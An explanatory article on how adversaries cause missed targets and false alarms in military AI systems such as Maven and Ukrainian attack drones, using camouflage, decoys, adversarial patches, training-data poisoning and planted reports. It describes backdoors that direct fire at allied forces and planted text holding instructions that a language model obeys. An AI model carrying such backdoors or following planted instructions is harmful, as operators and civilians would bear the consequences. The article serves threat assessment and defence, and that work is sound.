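# How adversaries cause false negatives and false positives in military AI decision systems

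## How a military AI decision system can be made to miss targets or raise false alarms

Military AI decision systems are computer programs that help armed forces find targets, sort intelligence and warn of attack. Most current ones use machine learning. Engineers show a model thousands of examples, such as photographs of tanks or recordings of radio traffic, and adjust its internal numbers until it recognizes similar things in new material. The operator is the force that runs such a system and acts on its output.

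A military AI decision system can miss something that is there (a false negative) or report something that is not (a false positive). Some of these errors are accidental, but adversaries cause others deliberately. For example, an adversary might paint a vehicle, build a plywood dummy, corrupt training examples or plant reports.

### Military use in 2026

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the Defense Department. It is a decision-support system, software that analyses data and gives a person warnings, targets or recommendations. Maven combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps, and it processes about six million pages of text a day (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel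 use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, working with Maven in 2022, did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. If a few people handle hundreds of targets a day, they cannot spend long checking each one, and much then depends on the software being right.

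Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now do part of the reading and writing. By September 2026, the Pentagon had moved all Maven work off Anthropic's models after a contract dispute, and Maven's users had turned to newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and to xAI's Grok, according to an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Outside Maven, 1.5 million Pentagon workers use a general chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

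In Ukraine, the AI often runs on the weapon itself. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone whose neural network was trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes how a pilot steers the drone towards the area, selects a target and waits for a red flash that signals a lock, after which the drone flies the last 500 metres alone. A Ukrainian air force colonel says in Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* that Russia has put machine vision on its jet-powered Geran-4 drones. The same article says several units are testing SPECTR, a Ukrainian decision-support system that proposes options to commanders.

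### From sensor to commander

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways follow a hypothetical strike from the first data to the final decision. Enemy vehicles are hidden at a site. A satellite photographs the site, a receiver intercepts conversations between enemy commanders, and nearby civilians post on social media about unusual military movement. The satellite, the receiver and the civilians are all sensors in a loose sense.

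Models then examine each stream. An object detector would mark where objects are in the photograph and name their class. Other models handle sound, radar and text, and language models draft the briefings. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labour and warns that a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another. Next, sensor fusion combines the findings of several sensors into one judgement. In the hypothetical case, it puts the site on a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of harm to civilians.

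A human analyst then selects the site and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When new intelligence suggests that the vehicles are about to leave, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already nearby. The only munition those aircraft carry has a larger blast radius, so the commander, with a military lawyer, must weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians. If the commander approves an artillery strike, Maven can send the target data and the fire order directly to the guns, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain.

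Each link in the chain passes on a conclusion without most of the raw data behind it. The commander sees an entry on a list with a confidence level beside it, but probably never sees the few dozen pixels the detector relied on. For this reason, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the system has shaped the decision before any human takes part. The problem is worse when the system misses a target. If no sensor's model reports the vehicles, the site does not get onto the list, and the analyst and commander have nothing to question.

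On an attack drone the chain is much shorter. One camera feeds one model, there is no fusion, and the pilot is both analyst and commander. The pilot also chooses the target before the model finishes its work. If the drone loses its lock on a tank in the final 500 metres and locks onto something else, the pilot can't correct it while the enemy is jamming the radio link.

### False negatives, false positives and the detection threshold

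Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 farmyards, ten of which contain missile launchers. The base rate, the share of cases with a real target, is 1 per cent. The object detector gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for pictures that more closely resemble the launchers in its training data. The operator has set the detection threshold at 0.8, so the system raises an alarm for any score above that.

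A launcher under a camouflage net scores 0.6, and the system does not report it. Failing to report a real target is called a false negative. In another yard, a grain lorry with a long pipe on its back scores 0.85, and the system raises an alarm. This is a false positive, or false alarm, because the system has reported a target that is not there.

The operator can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. At a threshold of 0.5, the system finds the launcher under the net but also reports more lorries. Raising the threshold to 0.9 stops it from reporting the lorry but makes it miss more launchers. No threshold removes both errors as long as some lorries score higher than some launchers. With 990 empty yards, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than the ten real finds.

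An adversary can cause both kinds of error by changing the scores the system assigns. A camouflage net can lower a real launcher's score below the threshold, and a wooden launcher in an empty yard can raise that yard's score above it. Decoys can also cause misses indirectly. An operator who has sent patrols to enough wooden launchers may raise the threshold to avoid wasted trips, and the system will then miss some real launchers that have no camouflage.

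### RAND's vignette: hide the asset or flood the searcher

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, published in 2022 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes a scenario involving both missed targets and false alarms. An operator uses three kinds of sensor to look for one high-value enemy asset. Cameras take ordinary images. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from many radar echoes gathered along a flight path, so it works at night and through vegetation. Signals intelligence sensors intercept the enemy's transmissions. People can look at only a small share of this data, so AI models examine each feed and a fusion system decides whether the asset is present. Because the asset matters so much, humans then check every positive detection.

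The adversary knows that the operator relies on AI and that each detection takes staff time to check. It can hide the asset through camouflage and concealment to cause false negatives, set out decoys (false objects or signals that resemble real ones) to cause false positives, or do both. Enough false positives will tie up the staff who check detections, "at least until Blue is forced to ignore the AI system" (Blue is RAND's name for the operator). Once the operator ignores the system, it also misses the system's detections of real assets, so the decoys have the same effect as camouflage.

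The human check in this scenario protects only against false positives, since nobody reviews what the system did not report. Zhang and colleagues add that decoys have a drawback for the adversary, because every decoy the operator recognises becomes a new training example, whereas an attack that hides something aims to go unnoticed and may never supply one. But the vignette favours the operator by including only one prized asset and staff to confirm each sighting. A campaign of 340 strikes a day leaves no time for such checks.

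The adversary's task also depends on how the fusion system settles disagreements between sensors. If one sensor's report is enough for an alarm, the adversary must beat all three sensors to hide an asset but only one to pass off a decoy. If all three must agree, hiding the asset from the radar alone is enough, but a decoy must look right, reflect radar correctly and transmit. Under a majority vote, the adversary must beat two sensors in either case.

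The RAND team tested only the hiding option, partly for lack of time and money and partly because its sponsor preferred it, and left decoys for later work. Its main finding, that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, therefore covers only half of the vignette and does not apply to false alarms.

### Three points of entry

An adversary can attack the system by altering the scene or signal that its sensors record. Researchers call it an evasion attack when someone changes the input of a finished model to make it err. To fool a camera, the adversary may use paint or an adversarial patch, which is a computed pattern, printed or painted, that disturbs a model when it appears in the scene. Against radar the adversary may use a metal reflector, and against signals intelligence an altered transmission. Zhang and colleagues assume that the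 adversary has to work physically in this way. To change the pixels digitally, between sensor and model, the adversary would first have to break into the operator's network, where it could do more destructive things. The assumption is reasonable, although an intruder who wants to stay inside for months might well prefer a few quiet changes to the data over open sabotage.

An adversary can also cause errors by altering the data used to train the model, which is called a poisoning attack. One kind plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a model that passes all its tests but directs fire at allied forces when the trigger appears in the field. Some military training data are inherently open to enemy influence. A drone model trained on combat footage, for example, learns from images of the adversary's own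 vehicles, which the adversary has painted and positioned as it chose. Using that influence to cause a planned error in the finished model is much harder than merely appearing in the footage.

The third point of entry is the reports the system reads. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that a decision-support system takes in social media feeds, material from the open internet, commercially bought data and military chat, as well as sensor and intelligence reports. Anyone can post to some of these sources. A planted text may contain a false fact, or an instruction that a language model follows as though it came from its user. No staff could check six million pages a day for signs of forgery. False reports can also make a decoy more convincing. If a dummy tank appears in a satellite image and a supposed local resident posts about tanks on the road, the fusion system receives two findings that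 look independent but come from the same adversary.

An attack's success depends partly on what the adversary knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the adversary has full knowledge of the model and computes the change that will degrade its performance most. In a black-box attack, the adversary has no access to the model and builds the attack on a substitute. Black-box attacks are possible because an attack built on one model can also succeed against another, which is called transfer. Zhang and colleagues expect a real adversary to have partial knowledge of the model.

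### Errors without an adversary

AI systems also miss targets and raise false alarms without interference. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, says that automatic target recognition on Russian drones still produces a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). He does not attribute them to Ukrainian deception. In RAND's outdoor trial, one of three models often labelled a Jeep as a building even when no patch was present. That model was trained on satellite images of towns, had no category for Jeeps, and was tested in high desert.

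Ordinary errors and errors caused by an adversary call for different remedies. An operator can estimate the rate of ordinary error by testing the system on realistic material, and can expect roughly the same rate in similar conditions. An adversary looks for the conditions in which the system does worst and tries to create them, so a rate measured in peacetime may be a poor guide to performance under attack. Yet the two kinds of error can look identical on the screen. RAND's researchers could tell them apart because they filmed the Jeep both with and without patches, but an operator in wartime seldom has footage of the same target without the adversary's changes.

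In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an ordinary chatbot error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had given the chatbot classified signals intelligence and open information, including details from the ship's manifest, and it wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to write this up as an intelligence report, which circulated across the military. Service members were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look and found the mistake, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which relays the account four people gave to CNN. The Defense Department declined to discuss the episode but said it verifies all intelligence rigorously, The Daily Beast's *Pentagon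 Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reported.

This was an ordinary false positive, and nobody has suggested that China or Iran planted anything. But a forged manifest could have entered at the same point and been handled by the same people. Because the forgery would have matched the chatbot's conclusion, the officials who checked at the last moment would have had a harder time finding the error.

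## What detection theory predicts when an adversary causes errors

A wooden decoy launcher in a farmyard may make the operator waste one patrol, or lose the chance to find a real launcher elsewhere. Which happens depends on how rare real targets are, how many alarms the staff can check, and what they do when there are more alarms than that. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate the outcome. Radar engineers were working out the odds of missed echoes and false alarms in the 1940s, and psychologists now apply the same ideas to people, such as airport staff who look for knives in X-ray images.

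### Overlapping scores and the ROC curve

Detection theory assumes that each case produces a single score, which measures the evidence that a target is present. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) explains the standard version, in which the scores are noisy and so vary even among harmless bags. Bags with a weapon score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of harmless bags, so no threshold completely separates the two groups.

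The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real targets that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of target-free cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where the system never raises an alarm to the corner where it always does. The curve is a straight diagonal for a detector that guesses, but it rises steeply at first for a good detector, which can find most targets while raising few false alarms.

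The simplest model assumes that both sets of scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width. A single number, d′, then describes the whole curve of TPR against FPR. It is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it equals z(TPR) − z(FPR), where z converts a proportion into the matching position on the bell curve. The assumption of equal width often fails. When Sterchi and colleagues had 124 airport security officers rate their confidence about each bag, the ratings implied that scores for bags with weapons were about twice as spread out as scores for harmless bags, perhaps because some weapons are much harder to recognise. Scores for launchers are probably more spread out too, since some are photographed under trees and others in the open.

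An operator who moves the threshold picks a different point on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, but camouflage and decoys change the curve itself by altering the distributions of scores for targets and non-targets.

### Why most alarms are false when targets are rare

How much an alarm is worth also depends on the base rate, written here as π. Real targets that raise an alarm make up π × TPR of all cases, and target-free cases that raise one make up (1 − π) × FPR. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

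π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

People tend to ignore the base rate, π, when they estimate such probabilities by intuition, so their estimates can be far off. Suppose a medical test is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

Axelsson applied the formula to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published in 2000. In its example, a small network with one security officer produces a million log entries a day, and two intrusions leave traces in ten entries each, so π is 0.00002. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent are real. Lowering the TPR has much less effect. If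 the first detector caught only 70 per cent of intrusions, the share of real alarms would fall from 67 to 58 per cent. An adversary who wants to make alarms worthless therefore does better to raise the FPR than to lower the TPR.

### An invented example: 20 launchers in 100,000 tiles

In this invented example, an operator cuts satellite images of a region into 100,000 tiles, of which 20 contain one launcher each, so π is 0.0002. The object detector has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.001. Analysts have time to check 150 alarms before the launchers move, and a check always shows whether the tile contains a launcher.

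With no attack, the detector detects 18 launchers and raises about 100 false alarms. Only 15 per cent of the 118 alarms are real, but the analysts can check them all and find the launchers. In the equal-width model, this detector has a d′ of 4.37. Other thresholds on its curve would give the following results.

| FPR | TPR | Launchers reported | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
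| 0.01 | 0.98 | 19.6 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 18.0 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.0001 | 0.74 | 14.9 | 10 | 60% |

Now suppose the adversary hides its launchers well enough to cut the TPR to 0.5. The detector reports ten launchers, and the analysts find all ten. They have about 40 checks to spare, but if they lower the threshold to use them, they find less than one more launcher on average.

The operator may also fail to notice that anything has changed. The number of alarms drops from 118 to 110, but chance alone moves the number of false alarms by about ten either way. More than 99.98 per cent of the tiles without an alarm are empty, which also looks reassuring. Axelsson saw no cause for concern in the equivalent figure for intrusions, but in a hunt for launchers it is close to meaningless, because it would still be 99.98 per cent if the detector missed all 20.

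Suppose instead that the adversary leaves the launchers alone and puts 200 decoys in empty tiles, each with a 0.7 chance of raising an alarm. That adds about 140 alarms, bringing the total to about 258. The detector still flags 18 launchers, but if the analysts pick 150 alarms at random, they check only 58 per cent of the total and find about 10.5 launchers. The false positives have caused nearly as many false negatives as the camouflage did, even though the detector recognises launchers as well as before.

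Because the analysts have spare capacity, the first 45 or so decoys take up only the operator's time. Each decoy after that displaces real launchers from the sample.

### The damage depends on the operator's response

Analysts find more launchers by checking the highest-scoring alarms first than by picking alarms at random. With the same 150 checks, they find about 16.2 launchers, since real launchers still outscore these decoys on average. Raising the threshold until 150 alarms remain gives the same result. The figure depends little on the assumption that the score distributions are equally wide. If the scores of launchers and decoys are twice as spread out as those of empty tiles, as in the airport study, the analysts find 16.9.

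Other responses give very different results. With 108 more checks, the analysts would find all 18 reported launchers, and the decoys would only have added work. If the operator instead switches off the detector and has the analysts check 150 random tiles, they will find 0.03 launchers on average. A commander who strikes every alarm unchecked hits 18 launchers and about 240 other places, roughly 100 of which contain neither a launcher nor a decoy, and some of which may contain people. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. Axelsson expected staff who saw mostly false alarms to soon learn to ignore every alarm, which would be the worst choice in this example.

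Much also depends on how convincing the decoys are.

| Chance that a decoy raises an alarm | Total alarms | Launchers found, checking at random | Launchers found, checking highest scores first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 178 | 15.2 | 17.7 |
| 0.5 | 218 | 12.4 | 17.2 |
| 0.7 | 258 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| 0.9 | 298 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 0.99 | 316 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

Crude decoys do little harm to an operator who checks the highest scores first. At 0.9, the detector gives decoys and launchers the same scores, so ranking helps only by moving ordinary false alarms to the bottom of the list. At 0.99, the detector scores decoys higher than launchers, and checking the highest scores first becomes worse than checking at random. This could plausibly happen because a decoy parked in the open shows every feature the model has learned, while a real launcher tends to stand under trees.

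An adversary can get a similar effect by combining camouflage with decoys. If camouflage cuts the TPR to 0.5 and each of the 200 decoys has a 0.7 chance of being flagged, the analysts find 6.0 launchers by checking flagged objects at random and only 7.3 by checking the highest-scoring ones first. Ranking helps little because the camouflaged launchers score lower than the decoys on average.

The example favours the adversary in some ways. It assumes ten decoys for every launcher and leaves out their cost. It also assumes a fixed detector, whereas a real operator could retrain it on the decoys its analysts had recognised, as Zhang and colleagues point out. On the other hand, it leaves out mistakes by analysts, who will sometimes take a good decoy for a launcher when they see only a satellite image.

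### Finders and hiders

Strategists similarly debate whether AI helps searchers more than hiders over the course of whole wars. Optimism about searching predates modern machine learning. Around 2000, the American admiral Bill Owens predicted that US commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) quote and reject his prediction and similar later ones.

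The finders still have a serious case. Sensors are now cheap and numerous, and models can go through their output far faster than people can. New America, a US think tank, observes that armies now fire precision munitions in large numbers at targets found by military and commercial sensors, which makes deception harder. Detection theory also supports the finders. Suppose the operator in the invented example adds a radar that is as good as the camera and whose errors are unrelated to the camera's. Summing the two scores raises d′ from 4.37 to 6.18. Plywood decoys that fool the camera but return nothing to the radar then hardly matter. With a suitable threshold, the system raises about 38 alarms, including 19.7 of the 20 launchers.

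That result assumes unrelated errors, and Geist and Blumenthal, both then at RAND, object to assumptions of this kind. To see everything, a finder must combine reports from many sources into tracks of many targets. The algorithms for this work fairly well with little noise or clutter but get worse quickly with more. They rely on approximations that sometimes give wrong answers, and an adversary who knows the approximations can look for cases where they fail. Geist and Blumenthal add that some analysts think the usual methods are unsound even with good data. A decoy with a metal reflector and a radio would make the camera, the radar and the signals receiver err together, so the arithmetic in the previous paragraph would no longer apply.

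Geist and Blumenthal also argue that the hider has better information than the finder. The hider knows where its forces are and can measure them as often as it likes, while the finder has to learn from incomplete data that the hider may have falsified. They expect hiders to use this advantage to build "fog of war machines", which would plan deception automatically. One part could be a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fakes, another learns to detect them, and each improves against the other. These networks can make photographs of people who do not exist, and might also make false radar or radio signatures of military equipment. Karadeniz (2025), in a review that shares the title of Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, lists signal spoofing and radar deception among the machine's other parts.

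Historical evidence supports this only weakly. The British planners who convinced Germany that the Allies would land at Calais in 1944 worked rather like students planning a hoax, according to a study the two authors quote. If amateurs could do that, a systematic planner might do it more often. But two problems remain even with better software. Commanders have usually been reluctant to divert troops and equipment from fighting to deception, and a deception that the enemy sees through is worse than none.

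A 2026 RAND report by Burdette, Phillips and colleagues takes a more moderate position. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, the report finds that AI will improve detection, but that armed forces can still contest it if they invest in deception, including AI that coordinates deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* says the report describes hypothetical software that directs swarms of decoys, times troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generates false radio traffic and occasionally reveals real forces to add to the confusion.

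The report also argues that fusing information is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This argument is weaker than it looks, because NP-hardness describes the worst cases and finders do not need a perfect answer. In the invented example, they need a list of 150 tiles that contains most of the launchers. The hider would have to keep producing cases that defeat good approximations, and nobody has shown that it can do so with real decoys and terrain. The report's other point, that no intelligence, however great, can analyse information it does not have, is harder to rebut.

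The 2019 article, the 2023 book and the 2026 report are not three independent judgements, since Geist had a hand in all of them. Others share parts of the view. Layton (2021), in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, sums up the near-term military use of AI as "find and fool", because AI is better and faster than people at picking objects out of clutter but is also easy to deceive. War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, from October 2026, proposes that a decoy either creates a false picture or, at worst, uses up analysts' attention and classifiers' capacity before they reject it. Its author founded a company that makes decoys, so he has an interest in the claim, but he calls both effects hypotheses because outsiders cannot observe the output of the enemy's classifiers.

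The two sides also make different assumptions about what is scarce. In the invented example, decoys cause misses only because people can check no more than 150 alarms. The RAND report considers what happens once AI has removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. If software could check all 258 alarms as well as an analyst does, flooding the searcher would achieve nothing. The hider would need decoys that stay ambiguous however long anyone examines them, which are much harder to build than a plywood launcher. For now, staff time does seem scarce, so decoys only need to be good enough to get onto the list.

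Finders and hiders also don't always need the same degree of success. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* applies the dispute to nuclear weapons. If AI made the battlefield transparent, a state might be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. If Geist is right, AI-assisted deception would make such a strike too uncertain to try, and deterrence would hold. The attacker would have to find almost every launcher. In the invented example without deception, the chance that the detector reports all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, if the misses are independent. Raising the TPR to 0.99 increases the chance to 82 per cent, but there is still nearly one chance in five that a launcher survives to fire back. A few missed detections don't give an army's tanks the same protection in a conventional war,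 because an enemy that finds half of them can already do great damage.

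## Threat assessments: why defence systems face more determined adversaries than commercial ones

Building 200 decoys, or computing a pattern to paint on the roof of a vehicle, takes money and skilled people, so an adversary will do it only if it expects enough in return. Writers on military AI often assume that armed forces have adversaries who will make the effort. The philosopher David Danks argued this in IEEE Spectrum in 2020. A few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car speed through a stop sign, but the tape has to go in exactly the right places, so a civilian operator might hope that nobody will bother. Danks wrote that armed forces cannot count on this because they send AI into places where "the other side has the time, energy, and ability" to prepare such attacks and has the most control over the surroundings.

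Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO air power centre, repeated the passage almost word for word, citing Danks. The claim sounds right, but neither essay contains any data. A test of it should start with who attacks commercial systems, because far more of that evidence is public.

### Who attacks commercial systems

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3 per cent) said that someone or something had got round one of their AI systems or workflows. The researchers found that only five of the descriptions concerned the machine learning itself. The others described data breaches or ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power, or were too vague to classify.

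Two of the five cases concerned driverless vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Another concerned job seekers who spammed a recruitment system. In a fourth, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The fifth respondent gave almost no details. No respondent described an attack by a rival with its own laboratory. Respondents who thought evasion attacks irrelevant to them mostly said that outsiders could not reach the data, or that the attack made no sense for their product. Seven doubted that any attacker would want to try.

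The survey probably undercounts attacks, because respondents could report only what they had noticed, and an evasion attack works best when nobody notices it. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. Grosse and colleagues also recruited respondents through their own contacts and online groups, so the sample was not random.

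Many laboratory attacks depend on gradients, which show which small changes to an input would change a model's score the most. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved calculating gradients. They also examined data from a security company's detector for phishing sites, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages. Most of them looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

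Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title, that real attackers don't compute gradients, because a finished web page seldom reveals how its maker arrived at it. But later work has not overturned the claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies systems that detect network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese for the absence of any known case of attackers using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could do without gradients by changing a file at random and keeping the changes that help.

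Public catalogues of attacks can overstate the threat to commercial systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted.

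Commercial systems that detect spam and fraud also face determined adversaries. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on interviews at European start-ups, found that semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems was already under way. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spammer on Facebook must get past four layers of defence that mix machine learning with simpler methods, which suggests that Facebook expects persistent attacks. Guardio's *AccountDumpling*, a security company's account of its own investigation, describes a phishing operation with about 30,000 victims. The criminals sent their messages through Google so that Gmail would accept them, tracked victims on live control panels and kept changing their methods. Guardio has a commercial interest in alarming its readers, but it traced the operation in detail and contacted many of the victims.

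Danks's comparison holds for firms that nobody has a reason to attack, but skilled people attack spam filters every day for a living.

### Armies and spammers compared

A spammer wants money and moves on when a target costs more than it pays. A state at war may value keeping one missile launcher hidden more than any fraud could earn, so it can keep trying at a loss. Its attacks need not be more elaborate, because armies also prefer the cheapest method that works, and Zhang and colleagues found that simpler ways to hide things are often cheaper than computed attacks.

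States can also be patient. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few attempts as possible, the winning team submitted last and needed 320 attempts, while the third-placed team submitted first and needed 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. A military laboratory can work that slowly for years in peacetime. Even a rich state cannot buy unlimited expertise, though. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts has done most to limit what cyber operations achieve strategically, and that AI will ease the shortage. AI will presumably ease it for criminals and small armed groups as well. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* adds that a cyberattack often takes less expertise and money than building the system it targets,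 so even a poor adversary may be dangerous.

An adversary hiding from a military system can tolerate fewer failures than a spammer can, which gives the military operator an advantage. A spam filter that stops 99.9 per cent of a million messages still lets 1,000 through, and that can be enough for the spammer to make a profit. Suppose a launcher's camouflage defeats the detector nine times out of ten, and a satellite passes over ten times. If the passes are independent, the launcher has only a 35 per cent chance of staying hidden throughout, and its crew may not survive the first failure. Decoys are more like spam, since an army can put out hundreds and accept losing most of them.

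Danks's point about military adversaries controlling the scene is weaker than it first appears. An army can paint its vehicles and choose where to park them, but it does not control the weather, the light or the height of the enemy's camera. A spammer has more control over what a commercial filter receives, because he chooses every character of a message and knows that the filter will receive exactly those characters. The contrast between military and commercial systems holds much better for driverless cars, because no enemy has arranged the streets they drive through.

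An adversary's chance to study a model, military or commercial, depends mostly on where the model runs. An attack drone that carries its own model may come down in enemy territory more or less intact, and engineers who can extract the model can then attack it with full knowledge of how it works. A criminal can study a commercial antivirus program more easily, by buying a copy and running it at home. Facebook's filter and the Maven Smart System are harder to study because both run on computers that the adversary never holds.

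States have far more freedom to act than the criminals who attack commercial systems. Criminals must avoid the police, and a court can shut down their servers, whereas a state answers to no police force. The laws of war expressly permit camouflage, decoys and misinformation. A state can also send spies to the company that supplies the model, or destroy the satellite that provides its data.

Commercial operators can learn from their mistakes more easily than military ones. When spam gets through, users report it, and the company can retrain its filter on the new examples. An army gets no such report when its detector misses a launcher. Both sides adapt quickly in a long war, but in peacetime an army may go for years without seeing the methods an enemy has prepared, then face them all in the first week of a war.

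Errors also do far more harm in war. A spam filter's mistake leaves a nuisance in the inbox or a genuine email in the junk folder, and a bank can refund a defrauded customer. But a launcher that the system misses may fire, and a strike on a grain lorry mistaken for a launcher kills the driver. These stakes help make an attack worth the adversary's effort. They also justify human checks that no email company could afford, at least when targets are few.

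### Secrecy and closed networks

A spammer can open an email account and send it test messages to see which ones arrive, but an adversary cannot submit photographs to Maven and read the scores. Apruzzese and colleagues call some commercial systems invisible, because attackers get no usable feedback and may not even know that machine learning has examined their input. Military systems on closed networks are usually even harder to observe, which leaves the adversary with black-box attacks, and these may not transfer to the target system.

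Adversaries' limited access to military systems is probably the operator's best advantage, but it is shrinking. Cloud services, satellites and undersea cables owned by companies now support critical command and control (C2) functions, according to RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* Armed forces do not directly control that infrastructure. They also buy models that the public can use, such as ChatGPT and Grok. Anyone can test a false report on the public versions before planting it, although outsiders do not know how closely the military versions resemble them.

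Secrecy also makes it harder for operators to learn from each other. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that even civilian organisations have no practical standard for reporting AI security incidents. Armed forces have stronger reasons to keep such incidents secret. If one country discovers that a certain reflector fools its radar model, an ally that bought the same model may find out only in battle.

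### The assessments by RAND Europe and the Atlantic Council

Two research bodies assessed the military threat in 2026, and both paid more attention to the possible consequences of an attack than to how often attacks happen.

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a report by RAND's European branch for the British Foreign Office, uses five scenarios to examine attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure. It concludes that vulnerable AI makes British defence less credible to allies and adversaries, and that the perception of vulnerability is enough to have this effect. An enemy that believes it can blind a warning system may be bolder, whether or not it can. This is plausible because deterrence depends on beliefs, but an adversary that cannot test its attack beforehand doesn't know whether it will work, and that doubt could make it more cautious.

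RAND Europe also warns that attacks on AI may favour the offence over the defence, though this depends on which side relies more on AI. An aggressor gains time by corrupting a defender's warning system, but can itself be deceived if it needs AI to find the defender's hidden missiles, as in the nuclear case described by Perry World House. The scenarios were meant to illustrate the range of possible consequences, so they do not show which case is more common.

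Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, reports a study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. The study concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. But the consequences change once commanders depend on AI to see and decide, because interference with its data or models can then leave them unable to act under pressure.

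The experts whom Kunertova consulted expected four kinds of attack in particular:

- blinding the sensors on surveillance platforms
- spreading misinformation that fits no pattern the algorithms know
- damaging undersea cables
- spying on suppliers' laboratories

None of these requires an adversary to compute a pattern against a particular model. The experts also judged people to be the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, because people fall for phishing, have biases and lose skills they hand over to machines. Their expectations fit the commercial record, where attackers also prefer simple methods.

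Other specialists argue that some of these attacks are new in kind. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre distinguishes attacks that exploit weaknesses in machine-learning models from broader cyberattacks, and considers machine-learning systems more exposed than traditional software. Researchers have made an image classifier mistake a turtle for a rifle, and Danks observes that no ordinary deception would make an intelligence officer do the same.

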